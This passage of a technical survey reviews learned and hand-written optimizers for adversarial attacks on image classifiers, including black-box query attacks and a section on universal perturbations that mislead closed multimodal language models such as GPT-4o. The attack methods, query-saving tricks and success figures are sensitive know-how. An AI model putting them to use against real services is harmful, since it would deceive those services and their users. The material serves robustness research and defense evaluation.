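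Attack gradients are also less noisy than those in ordinary training, where the noise comes from using a random batch of examples at each step. An attack works on the loss of a single image, so its gradient is exact unless the defense adds randomness. This matters because short-horizon bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. In the simple quadratic problem that Wu and colleagues analyzed, the best rule for one step was also the best for the whole run when the gradients had no noise. The losses of real classifiers are not quadratic, though, so the theorem is only suggestive for attacks.

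Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, argue that learned optimizers also suit adversarial attacks because the tasks are so similar. Across attacks on one classifier, the loss function and the network stay the same, and only the image and its label change. The optimizer can specialize in this narrow family of problems, and every training image gives it another example to learn from. This advantage weakens when the attacker moves to a classifier that behaves differently.

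### Convolutional attackers trained with a classifier

The first researchers to train learned attackers alongside a classifier mostly wanted better defenses. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD computes ten attack gradients for every batch, which takes most of the training time. A learned attacker might produce equally strong perturbations from fewer gradients.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, used convolutional networks that take in a whole image, unlike the coordinate-wise optimizer. They compared three versions:

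- The naive attacker receives only the image, so it is a generator like those in the previous section.
- The gradient attacker receives the image and the classifier's gradient for that image, and outputs a perturbation.
- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker's network twice, with a new gradient for the second step.

After each batch, they updated the attacker to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it. The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet, a large classifier, on CIFAR-10. The accuracies for PGD training come from Mądry and colleagues. "Own attacker" means the attacker that the classifier trained with.

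| Attack used in training | Seconds per epoch | No attack | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – |
| Naive attacker | 294 | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Gradient attacker | 618 | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 49.68% |
| Two-step attacker | 805 | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 52.71% |

The naive attacker was fast but gave no protection against PGD. The two attackers that received gradients produced more robust classifiers than PGD training did, in about half to two-thirds of the time. With one or two gradients, each also reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained against it more than 20 steps of PGD did, but less than 100 steps did.

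These figures should be treated with some caution. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method's published results using the published settings, without access to the original code.

Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to more steps in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. Their method, L2LDA, applies its network recursively and includes randomness, so the same image can lead to different perturbations. They aimed to expose more of the classifier's weaknesses than a single fixed perturbation could. In their released code, the attacker takes ten steps, and an extra term in its training loss encourages variety. According to the code's notes, they chose when to stop training by looking at test performance, which tends to make reported accuracy slightly too high.

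### Xiong and Hsieh's 120-parameter rule

Xiong and Hsieh first checked whether PGD's fixed step size was worth improving. They added a line search to the attack on an MNIST classifier, which tries a large step and keeps halving it until the loss rises enough. This lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained model under attack from 87.33% to 86.09%. Training with the stronger attack raised accuracy under plain PGD to 88.71%. But every trial step needs another pass through the classifier, which makes the line search too slow for routine adversarial training, so they wanted a network that would choose good steps without the extra passes.

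They went back to the coordinate-wise design, with a separate memory for each pixel value. Their update is

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \delta_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient for one pixel value, $\delta_t$ is the move, and the memory $h_t$ is ten numbers that start at zero. The projection $\Pi$ works as in PGD. As printed, the equations compute each move from the old memory $h_t$, so the first move would be zero and every gradient would take effect one step late. A standard recurrent network would use the new memory $h_{t+1}$, as does the worked example below.

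The matrix $U$ turns one gradient into ten numbers, so it has 10 entries. $W$ combines the ten old memory values into ten new ones and has 100 entries, and $V$ reduces the memory to a single move with another 10. The same 120 parameters apply to every pixel of every image, whereas L2LDA's network has 500,944 parameters. The rule is this small because it ignores position, so it can't learn, for example, that neighboring pixels should move together, except to the extent that their gradients already reflect this.

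#### Why the rule has no bias terms

Layers in a neural network usually add a learned constant, or bias, before applying the tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed these biases because they cause unwanted updates near a maximum. Suppose the attack has found the best value for a pixel, so the gradient and the memory are both zero. A bias $b$ in the first equation would still move the pixel by $\tanh(b)$. If $b$ were 0.01, four such moves would carry a pixel from its original value to the limit of the 8/255 budget.

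Training could in principle reduce the biases to zero, but Xiong and Hsieh thought this unlikely with such short runs. Without biases, zero gradients produce no movement and reversing every gradient reverses every move, as in PGD.

#### How the rule is trained

For each image, the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy and runs for ten steps. The training objective for the rule is a weighted sum of the losses along the way,

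$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{10} t\; L\big(f(x_t),\, y\big),$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the entries of $U$, $V$ and $W$. The weight on each loss grows with the step number. The tenth step gets 18% of the total weight and the first gets about 2%, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted all steps equally. The final result counts most, but the rule also gets credit for raising the loss early. Xiong and Hsieh found that including the intermediate steps worked better than counting only the last one.

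After each batch, training adjusts $\phi$ to increase this sum and adjusts the classifier to decrease the loss on the final images. An epoch took 268.5 seconds with the learned rule, compared with 1,972 seconds for L2LDA. Ordinary PGD training took roughly half as long as the learned rule.

### A pixel that overshoots

A simple case shows what memory can add. A pixel starts at 0.50, and the loss is highest at 0.508, with a gradient of +1 below that value and −1 above it. PGD with a step size of 0.02 moves the pixel past the peak to 0.52, then back to 0.50.

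A minimal rule with memory keeps one number, $h$, which averages the old memory with the new gradient:

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + 0.5\,g_t, \qquad \delta_t = 0.02\,h_{t+1}.$$

This version of Xiong and Hsieh's network has one memory value instead of ten and omits the tanh's nonlinearity to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Gradient (both rules) | Pixel under PGD | Memory $h$ | Pixel under the memory rule |
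|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.505 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.520 | 0.375 | 0.5125 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.500 | −0.313 | 0.5063 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.520 | 0.344 | 0.5131 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.500 | −0.328 | 0.5066 |

PGD alternates between the same two values and never gets closer than 0.008 to the peak. The memory rule also keeps overshooting, but its steps shrink to about 0.0067, and after the first step it stays within 0.006 of the peak.

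Cutting PGD's step size to 0.0067 would shrink this pixel's back-and-forth moves just as much, but it would also slow down all the other pixels. If a second pixel's gradient is +1 at every step, the memory rule's moves grow from 0.010 to 0.015 to 0.0175, and the pixel reaches a budget of 0.03 on the third step. PGD with the smaller step size would take five steps. Memory lets the same rule take short steps where the gradient keeps reversing and long steps where it doesn't.

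Hand-written attacks can use memory too. The common momentum attack averages past gradients but then takes the sign of the average, which makes every step full-sized again. In the example, the sign of $h$ changes at every step, so an attack that used that sign would move exactly as PGD does. A person could easily write a rule that avoids this by keeping the size of the average. Training adds the choice of how the ten memory values respond to each gradient and to one another.

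### Faster, but not clearly stronger

Xiong and Hsieh tested the learned rule on a VGG-16 CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training. The classifier labeled 81.11% of unaltered images correctly. The table shows its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2LDA attacker | 10 | 43.55% |
| PGD | 10 | 42.32% |
| Learned rule | 10 | 41.07% |
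| PGD | 100 | 40.75% |
| Learned rule | 40 | 40.70% |

In ten steps, the learned rule closed about 80% of the gap between 10-step and 100-step PGD. Each step needs one gradient, as in PGD, and the 120-parameter network adds little computation, so the rule needed only about a tenth as much computation as 100-step PGD. On this and three other VGG-16 classifiers, it also produced a higher loss than PGD throughout the ten steps, and the difference was largest near the start.

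There is much less evidence that the learned rule reaches a better final result. With 40 steps, it beat 100-step PGD by 0.05 percentage points, or five of the 10,000 test images. Even that margin might disappear with better tuning, because Xiong and Hsieh used the same step size, a quarter of the perturbation budget, for both the short and long versions of PGD, and a smaller step might have helped the long one. The attack scores alone also don't show whether the two methods succeeded on the same images.

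Changing the loss made more difference than changing the update rule. Another VGG-16 was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images. The learned rule reduced its accuracy to 48.38%, and 100-step PGD reduced it to almost the same level, 48.30%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a fixed attack that uses a different loss, reduced it to 45.94%, finding failures that better optimization of the original loss would have missed.

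The L2LDA attacker was weaker than ten-step PGD on this classifier. In the code from Jang and colleagues, the attacker gets up to 48,000 more training updates against a finished classifier before attacking it. The comparison is fair to L2LDA only if it includes this extra training.

### Can a classifier adapt to its own attacker?

Training with the learned rule produced somewhat more robust classifiers. The next table gives accuracy without an attack and the lowest accuracy under any attack that Xiong and Hsieh tried. They trained each defense five times and reported the worst result.

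| Attack used in training | VGG-16, no attack | VGG-16, lowest | Wide ResNet, no attack | Wide ResNet, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.11% | 40.75% | 86.28% | 45.13% |
| Learned rule | 81.22% | 42.89% | 85.92% | 45.98% |
| L2LDA | 77.47% | 34.27% | 85.30% | 44.19% |

The learned rule gained 2.1 points on one architecture and 0.9 on the other. Adding it to TRADES gained 1.3 and 1.4 points. These gains are useful, but an epoch took about twice as long as with PGD. PGD training with roughly twenty steps would have taken about as long, but the main comparison leaves it out. L2LDA did badly on the VGG-16 but came within a point of PGD training on the Wide ResNet, so its poor VGG-16 result may be largely due to the settings.

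A classifier trained against one attacker only has to resist that attacker's images, so it can reach a low training loss by exploiting the attacker's weaknesses without becoming robust to other attacks. For example, the classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained against their naive attacker had 94.53% accuracy on ordinary images but 0.01% under PGD.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the better results of their other two attackers to the gradients those attackers receive as input. Each gradient is computed from the classifier's current weights, so it changes as soon as the classifier does. A generator without gradients can adapt only through further training, and by then the classifier has changed again.

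One way to check whether a classifier has adapted to its training attack is to measure how much its accuracy drops under a stronger one. For the VGG-16 trained with Xiong and Hsieh's learned rule, accuracy drops by only 0.32 points, from 43.21% to 42.89%. For the PGD-trained classifier, it drops by 1.57 points, from 42.32% under the ten-step attack used in training to 40.75% under 100 steps. By this measure, the classifier trained with the learned rule adapted less to its training attack.

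The L2LDA attacker trailed 100-step PGD by 2.0 points on the L2LDA classifier and by 2.8 points on the PGD-trained classifier, which had never trained against the L2LDA attacker. Adaptation to the attacker could explain only the first gap. A simpler explanation for both is that the attacker was weak in general, and weak training attacks produce weak defenses.

These comparisons rely heavily on gradient-based attacks, so a classifier with masked gradients could have appeared robust. Xiong and Hsieh checked for this by testing their classifier on adversarial images crafted against a separate PGD-trained network. It was 63.17% accurate on these images, well above its accuracy under direct attack, as expected if its gradients are not masked. This is reassuring, but their main tests include neither AutoAttack, which came out the same year, nor any gradient-free attack.

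Another result from Jiang and colleagues is harder to trust. They combined the gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which alters an image based on how its features compare with those of a second image, and spreads part of the first image's label evenly over every class except the second image's. The resulting classifier kept 79.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD, far more than the 52.12% they got with the two-step attacker. Its accuracy was almost six points lower, at 73.46%, under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. Because that attack also uses gradients, the gap suggests that the classifier's gradients were hindering PGD, so the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

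The order of training also matters. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), an earlier study of attack networks, distinguishes a minimax defense, which minimizes the damage from the best attacker that could respond to it, from a saddle point, where neither side can improve while the other stays fixed. Alternating updates prepare the classifier only for the attacker's current version, and the two sides may cycle without reaching either solution. A fairer test is to freeze the finished classifier and train a new attacker against it, as Hayes and Danezis did with generators.

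### Hand-written rules since then

Yang and colleagues returned to the recurrent update rule in 2021 and trained it across several models. Other researchers have built learned optimizers that need only the target model's scores. But learned white-box update rules seem to have attracted little interest since 2021. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly improved the update rule by hand, often to fix the overshooting that a recurrent network can learn to reduce.

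Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, trace the problem to the sign function. Since $\mathrm{sign}(g) = g/|g|$, a PGD step is an ordinary gradient step with a step size of $\alpha/|g|$. That step size grows as the gradient shrinks, which is the wrong behavior near a maximum. Their remedy multiplies the running average of gradients $m$ by a separate factor for each pixel,

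$$d_t = \min\big(1/|m_{t+1}|,\ d_{t-1}\big),$$

which can fall during the attack but never rise. In the overshooting example, this would behave much like the memory rule, with no training at all.

The evidence offered for instability comes from images crafted on a ResNet-50 and tested on another network, Inception-v3. The success rate of the plain sign attack fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. Overshooting may explain part of this drop, but the test measures transfer, and longer attacks can also fit the first network too closely. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the attack got worse at fooling the ResNet-50 itself.

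*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses PGD's fixed step size to save computation. If PGD has no randomness after its start and returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same cycle forever, as in the two-value example, so it can stop there without missing any new perturbations. Strong PGD attacks may be allowed thousands of steps, so when they serve as baselines for learned rules, stopping early lets them run with much less computation.

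Other recent methods change different parts of the step:

- *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign function with a separate scaling for each pixel, based on accumulated momentum.
- Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, test methods that always move toward a point inside the budget and therefore need no projection.
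- *SORA* (2026) derives a step size from the local shape of the loss for use in fast adversarial training. It reuses information from earlier steps, so the adjustment adds almost no cost.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists further attacks that use rules from Adam and related optimizers, along with a version of PGD that randomizes its step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD also has some memory. Habibi and colleagues explain that it adds momentum to each step and that its rule for reducing the step size helps it escape cycles.

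Hand-written rules can evidently capture much of what a small recurrent network might learn. There is also a hint of this in ordinary network training. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that the updates of learned optimizers differed clearly from Adam's but resembled those of Lion, a newer hand-designed method that takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Training an attack optimizer may therefore produce something close to a momentum attack, although nobody has shown this.

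The recent method closest to the learned rule is *DASH* (2025), which combines several attacks and links these combinations in stages. It learns how much weight to give each attack, but the rules inside the attacks remain hand-written. On one robust CIFAR-100 classifier, going from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 51.88% to 99.49%. *DASH* also scores how closely the altered images resemble the originals, and its success rates are hard to compare with robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

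## Learned starting points and search rules for attacks without gradients

The recurrent rules above need a new gradient at every step, which an attacker who sees only a model's output scores doesn't have. The attacker can estimate the gradient by sending altered images and comparing the scores, but this takes many queries, and each may cost money. A long run of almost identical images is also easy to spot, and Yatsura and colleagues suggest that a service could refuse to answer any series of inputs that all lie within a small distance of one another. Anything the attacker has already learned from other images or models is therefore more useful than it would be if gradients were available.

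### The price of a gradient

The most direct estimate changes one color value at a time. If $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone and $h$ is a small number, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

which takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries and ten steps of PGD would take 61,440. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, put the cost of a single gradient above 20,000 queries on Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger pictures.

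A cheaper estimate changes all the values at once in $q$ random directions $u_i$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\mu q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)\big]\,u_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a small step. With 50 directions this takes 51 queries, but 50 directions explore very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For this estimate and the true gradient, it averages only about 0.13.

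### Learning where to sample

*Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a learned optimizer built around the second estimate. "Zeroth-order" means the method uses values of the loss but not its derivatives. The optimizer has two recurrent networks with ten hidden units each, and both process every color value separately, as in the optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues.

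The update network turns the noisy gradient estimate into the next move. The sampling network takes the previous estimate and move and outputs a variance for each color value. A higher variance means the next random directions will change that value more, so the queries concentrate on the parts of the image that have mattered so far. If the whole gradient lay in a quarter of the color values, sampling only those would raise the cosine similarity from about 0.13 to about 0.25 with the same 50 directions.

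The search may ignore values that start to matter later. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between variance and bias. During an attack, they choose at random, with equal odds, between the learned variances and ordinary sampling. Using the learned variances more often made the attack faster but slightly worsened the final loss.

They first trained the update network with ordinary sampling, then froze it and trained the sampling network. Each training run lasted 200 steps, but they backpropagated errors through only 20 steps at a time. This truncation, combined with the noise in the estimates, creates conditions for short-horizon bias that white-box attacks mostly avoid.

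Training also requires the true gradient of the target's loss, although the finished attack does not. For an attacker who never has that gradient, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating it one value at a time. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 1.2 million queries for one training run on one image, so in practice the attacker needs their own model to train the attack on.

The optimizer trained on 100 images and then attacked 100 others, all against the same classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack loss faster and further than three tuned hand-written rules that used the same number of directions per step. Both networks contributed to this improvement. A hand-written method for adapting the sampling helped much less on MNIST and hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

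These results show that experience carries over to new images, but they provide little evidence about new models. An optimizer trained on MNIST needed fine-tuning to do about as well on CIFAR-10 as one trained there from scratch. Ruan and colleagues also found that a learned optimizer adapts poorly when a new task needs a different ratio of update to gradient, so they added a hand-tuned scaling factor. They report loss curves and penalize the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a budget, so their results cannot be compared with success rates from other attacks.

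### Predicting the gradient from the image

Du and colleagues avoid most of the gradient estimation by training a convolutional network, the meta attacker, to predict the gradient for every color value in an image. The network learns from classifiers that the attacker owns. For an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these were two VGG networks and a GoogLeNet.

Gradients differ from classifier to classifier, so Du and colleagues treat each classifier as a separate task and use a meta-learning method called Reptile. From the current weights $\theta$, Reptile trains briefly on each task $i$ to reach new weights $\theta_i'$. It then moves the shared weights part of the way toward the average result:

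$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i'-\theta).$$

If a weight starts at 0 and three tasks move it to 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, the average is 0.1, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the new starting value is 0.05. After many rounds, a little training from the starting weights should reach a good solution for any of the tasks. Reptile takes little compute because it does not differentiate through the inner training steps.

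The attack on a new CIFAR-10 classifier then runs in cycles of five steps. In one step, the attacker estimates the true gradient for only the 500 color values with the largest entries in the previous gradient map, and fine-tunes the network's weights to match. In the other four, the attacker uses the network's predicted gradient and needs only one query, to check whether the image already fools the target. A cycle takes about 1,005 queries, compared with more than 30,000 for estimating five full gradients. The whole network adapts to the target, while the schedule, the number of values and the step size stay fixed.

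The table compares this attack with AutoZOOM, the most economical earlier method in most of the tests. The Tiny ImageNet target is a VGG-19.

| Test | Meta attacker: success | Mean queries | AutoZOOM: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 94% | 1,583 | 100% | 3,112 |
| Tiny ImageNet, any wrong class | 99% | 3,278 | 100% | 8,904 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 93% | 3,667 | 100% | 9,082 |
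| Tiny ImageNet, chosen class | 54% | 11,498 | 87% | 53,778 |

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, highlights the meta attacker's query savings in targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a chosen class. Those savings are less impressive given that the meta attacker failed on almost half the images in Tiny ImageNet. If the query averages count only successful attacks, they exclude the hardest images.

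Meta-training on several classifiers reduced the number of queries. On MNIST, the meta-trained network needed 1,103 queries on average, compared with 1,899 for a network that had learned the gradients of a single classifier. The single-classifier network needed no fewer queries than a network with random weights, which averaged 1,721 but succeeded on only 91% of images. Even the random network can succeed because much of the attack's performance comes from fine-tuning the network during the attack.

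### A better start for an existing attack

The meta attacker looks much weaker beside random search. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, ran it on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, where it succeeded on 92.2% of images with a mean of 3,303 queries. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, succeeded on all of them with a mean of 73 queries. This test limited the largest change to any single value, whereas Du and colleagues had measured the overall size of the perturbation. That difference may have put their method at a disadvantage, but the gap is very large.

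Yin and colleagues keep attacks like Square Attack and train a network to give them a better starting point. Their meta conditional generator takes an image and some random numbers and outputs a perturbation. Different random numbers give different outputs, so the generator represents a distribution of likely perturbations for that image.

All of its training uses a surrogate model. The generator first learns to imitate perturbations that PGD found on the surrogate. Then comes Reptile, with each image as a task and four training steps per task. An attack on a hidden target has three stages:

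1. The attacker fine-tunes the last three layers of the surrogate to reproduce the target's recorded answers from earlier attacks. The other layers stay frozen.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the generator for a few steps on the new image, using gradients from the updated surrogate.
3. A perturbation from the generator becomes the starting point for an existing attack, which queries the target by its usual rules. The attacker records the answers for the next image.

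The table shows how this affected Square Attack. The last target is a commercial image-tagging service. Yin and colleagues tested 100 images on it, allowed 500 queries per image, and counted an attack as successful if it removed the top three labels.

| Target | Success, without and with | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, undefended | 100%, 100% | 227.3 → 39.7 | 144.5 → 1 |
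| ResNet-18, ImageNet, undefended | 100%, 100% | 72.8 → 31.7 | 26 → 1 |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training | 92.4%, 92.4% | 940.5 → 864.9 | 182 → 137 |
| ResNet-50, "free" adversarial training | 91.4%, 91.4% | 871.3 → 724.9 | 170 → 123.5 |
| Image-tagging service | 49%, 69% | 50.8 → 13.7 | 15.5 → 1 |

A median of 1 means that the generator's first perturbation fooled the target on more than half of the images where the attack succeeded, so most of the reduction in queries on undefended models comes from ordinary transfer from the surrogate. On adversarially trained models, where transfer is much harder, the mean query count fell by only 8% and 17%, and the success rate did not change. With another attack, SignHunter, the learned start lowered the success rate on the last ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 86.5%.

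Learning from the target's earlier outputs also added little. On the undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, a generator trained only to imitate PGD succeeded with its first perturbation on 35.2% of images. Meta-training and fine-tuning on a fixed surrogate raised this to 57.9%, and updating the surrogate with the target's outputs raised it to 60.1%.

### Meta-learning the perturbation itself

Reptile can also work directly on a perturbation, without a network. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* does this for attacks on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The attacker picks a target image and searches for a single perturbation that makes the model describe any photograph as if it showed the target.

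Each target image is a task. The inner loop takes projected sign steps on a small set of photographs, with gradients from open image encoders, and arrives at a perturbation $\delta_\tau$ for target $\tau$. The outer loop moves the shared starting point toward the average:

$$\delta_0 \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta_0+\eta(\bar\delta-\delta_0)\big).$$

The shared start already includes the pixel changes that the tasks agree on, while pixels that the tasks push in opposite directions start near zero. The attacker then refines this start for each target using 20 photographs and tests the result on 30 others. The closed model supplies no gradients or scores for this optimization, so the approach reduces the number of optimization steps on the surrogates, not the number of queries to the closed model.

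The next table gives success rates against GPT-4o, now an old model, on the other photographs. An attack counts as successful if the model's captions for the altered photograph and the target are similar enough.

| Passes of refinement | Learned start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.7% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 42.3% |
| 200 | 59.7% | 48.0% |
| 300 | 61.7% | 52.0% |

Fifty passes from the learned start did better than 300 from zero. Part of the benefit is speed, since the gap between the two starts shrank from almost 30 points to under 10, and the zero start was still improving when the test ended. On Gemini 2.0, the gap after 300 passes was 7.7 points. The comparison leaves out the work of learning the start, which is worthwhile only when the start is used on many targets.

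Another reason for caution is that both stages of the published algorithm draw on the same pool of target images, so the starting point may contain information about the test targets. The study also reports good results on new targets in a separate experiment.

### Meta Square Attack

Yatsura and colleagues left Square Attack's starting point alone and trained its search rule. Square Attack begins with a pattern of stripes. With $s_{t+1}$ for the square it proposes next, its rule for accepting changes is

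$$\delta_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\Pi(\delta_t+s_{t+1}) & \text{if this raises the loss,}\\ \delta_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The square changes red, green and blue by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ each, which gives eight possible colors. The original attack picks the position and color at random and sets the size by a fixed schedule, which halves the square's area when the attack has used 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its queries. AutoAttack's version starts with larger squares and stops at 5,000 queries, but shrinks them as if it had 10,000. Neither version adjusts its choices based on how well the attack is going.

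#### Two small controllers

Meta Square Attack keeps Square Attack's initial stripes, random positions and rule for accepting a change. One trained network chooses the size of each square and another chooses its color. Each network has two hidden layers of ten units and roughly 150 parameters.

The size controller has two inputs. One is the time, written as $\log_2(1+t/5000)$, which rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries. The other is a running success rate,

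$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25},\qquad R_0=1,$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. Dividing by 0.25 means that $R$ hovers around 1 when one square in four succeeds. With $\gamma=0.9$, a value chosen here for illustration, a few failed queries and one success give:

| Query | Did the loss rise? | $R$ |
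|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.000 |
| 1 | No | 0.900 |
| 2 | No | 0.810 |
| 3 | No | 0.729 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.056 |
| 5 | No | 0.950 |

Each failure or success removes a tenth of $R$, but a success also adds 0.4. The network maps $R$ and the time to a number $z$, and the width of the next square is $1+\sigma(z)(s_{\max}-1)$, rounded down, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and $s_{\max}$ is the maximum width.

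The color controller works similarly, except that each of the eight colors has its own success rate. If a white square fails, only the rate for white falls. The same network scores every color from its rate and the time, and the scores become probabilities. A minimum probability ensures that every color can still be chosen.

The controllers' inputs cover only the attack's progress and what has worked recently. They don't describe the image, the classes or the target's architecture, so the controllers have little to overfit.

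#### A greedy training signal

The controllers have to learn on a model with known gradients. In principle, the outer loop could differentiate the final loss back through the whole attack, but the attack involves hundreds or thousands of random proposals, each with a yes-or-no decision, so the gradient would be extremely noisy and might vanish or explode.

Yatsura and colleagues instead train every proposal to raise the loss at once. With $\omega$ for the weights of both controllers, the gradient for one image and one model is

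$$g=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\nabla_\omega\,L\big(f(x+\Pi(\delta_t+s_{t+1})),\,y\big),$$

and they treat the current perturbation $\delta_t$ as a constant, although earlier choices by the same controllers produced it. In the version they used, $L$ counts only improvements, so a square that fails sends back no signal at all.

Two further steps, rounding the square's width and choosing randomly among eight colors, have no useful derivative. During training, the squares can therefore have fractional widths, with a border that blends the old and new colors, and a standard approximation lets gradients pass through the color choice.

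The greedy signal has a short-horizon bias, with a horizon of a single step. Suppose a large square would raise the loss by 0.10 now and leave room for another 0.05 later, while a small one would raise it by 0.08 now and leave room for another 0.20. The small square allows the larger total increase (0.28 versus 0.15), but training favors the large one. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say the method works reasonably well anyway.

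#### What the controllers learned

The size controller shrinks the squares over time, as the hand-written schedules do, but more slowly when many proposals succeed. That makes sense because frequent success with large squares means the coarse pattern can still improve. In an artificial test with success rates unlike any in training, the controller followed the best sizes fairly well.

Against one defended model, the color controller chose black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under random choice. All eight colors share one network, so the controller has no built-in preference for a particular color and has to learn during each attack which ones work.

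### Results on new models and data sets

Yatsura and colleagues trained the controllers on a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 queries per attack. They then used the controllers to attack 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 1,000 different images. The table shows how much lower robust accuracy was with the learned controllers than with the better of the two hand-written schedules.

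| Queries | Mean gain (points) | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The learned attack's gain over hand-written schedules is consistent and useful at small query budgets. On one model, it brought accuracy down to 66.1% with 500 queries, while the hand-written schedules needed 1,000 to reach 66.5% and 66.6%. The gain almost disappears at 5,000 queries, which is five times the length of the training attacks.

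The size controller provides most of the early gain. On a model with a listed robust accuracy of 62.76%, it cut accuracy after 500 queries from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding the color controller cut it no further. After 5,000 queries, the gain came from the color controller instead. With the original size schedule, it cut accuracy to 67.2%, the same as both controllers together.

The same controllers also worked on other data sets without retraining. On two CIFAR-100 models, they gained 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries but only 0.1 and 0.4 at 5,000. On two robust ImageNet models, they gained about 2 points at 500 queries, and 1.2 and 2.3 points at 5,000. The standard errors for ImageNet are mostly above one point, so the individual differences there are not very reliable.

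The learned version's gains were by far the largest on undefended ImageNet models when the attack had to produce a specific class. After 2,500 queries to a VGG-16, it had failed on 16.5% of the images, compared with 51.5% for Square Attack. But on an undefended Inception-v3, when any wrong class counted, its failure rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than Square Attack's after both 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

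One training model was enough here but useless for the meta attacker of Du and colleagues. That attacker learns gradient maps, which depend on the particular classifier, whereas the network here learns rules such as "use smaller squares when few succeed", which make sense for almost any classifier.

### Fewer queries or more failures

RobustBench also lists each model's robust accuracy under much stronger attacks, which helps readers tell whether an attack breaks the same images sooner or breaks images that no other attack could.

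After 5,000 queries of Meta Square Attack, accuracy was still above the listed figure for all 16 models, by about 6 points on average. The smallest gap was 56.8% against a listed 53.34%, and the largest was 54.1% against 41.44%. The listed figures come from the full test set and these results from 1,000 images, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size on every model.

The listed figures come largely from white-box attacks, so there is no reason to expect a black-box attack to match them. Meta Square Attack's benefit is that it saves queries. Its totals don't suggest that it finds more failures than existing attacks do with full access to the model and enough computation.

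Under another norm, which limits the overall size of the perturbation, the learned version's lead over the better schedule grew with more queries, from 0.3–1.1 points at 500 queries to 1.3–2.1 points at 5,000 on five models. The lead would have shrunk if the learned version were only faster at reaching the same end point. The models' accuracy under the learned attack was still 8 to 10 points above their listed robust accuracies.

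### Starting from nothing on every image

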